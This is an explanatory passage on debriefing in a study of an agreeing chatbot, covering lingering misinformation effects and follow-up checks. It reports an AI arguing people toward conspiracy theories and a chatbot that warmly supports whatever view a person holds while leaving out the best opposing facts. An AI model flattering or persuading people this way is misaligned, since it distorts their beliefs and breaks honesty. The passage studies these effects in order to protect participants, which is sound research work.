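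### Debriefing and its effects

A study that hardens real views could harm its participants, for example by making a supporter of the charge less willing to listen to a neighbour who will lose money because of it. The researchers therefore need consent, an ethics review and a *debriefing*, in which they explain the study's purpose and try to correct any false impressions it has left. Some participants' views may also change a great deal. In the conspiracy experiment by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 7% of the people who heard an AI argue for a theory moved at least 40 points towards it, according to another version of their paper, *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026).

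A routine debriefing may not be enough. In *What happens after debriefing?*, Greenspan and Loftus (2022) gave people misinformation about a video and interviewed them about a week later. Some still endorsed the misinformation after being debriefed. In a second experiment, a debriefing that explicitly named and described the misinformation eliminated its effect on memory. The equivalent for the agreeing chatbot would be to tell people that it would have supported the opposite view just as warmly, and to show them the best facts it left out.

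Because of the test a month later, some participants can't learn the full purpose of the study until it is over. Athabasca University's *Principle H* quotes a 1982 American Psychological Association text that gives researchers who delay a debriefing a "special responsibility" to prevent harm in the meantime. In this study, researchers could debrief everyone who has read the counterargument on the day, so that only the others have to wait. They could also tell participants before the study begins that they will receive some information later.

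The researchers should then check whether the effects of agreement persist after the debriefing. They could ask everyone who finished on the day to rate the charge again a month later, in a survey that doesn't mention the chatbot. If the effects are gone, people from the agreeing and neutral groups should give similar ratings, and an equivalence test can check whether any remaining gap is small enough to ignore. The gap might have closed without the debriefing, so the comparison can't show that the debriefing was responsible, but it can show whether participants still need help. *Fool me twice* describes a longer check, in which researchers contacted 630 people six months after a study involving invented news stories and compared their memories with those of 474 new recruits.
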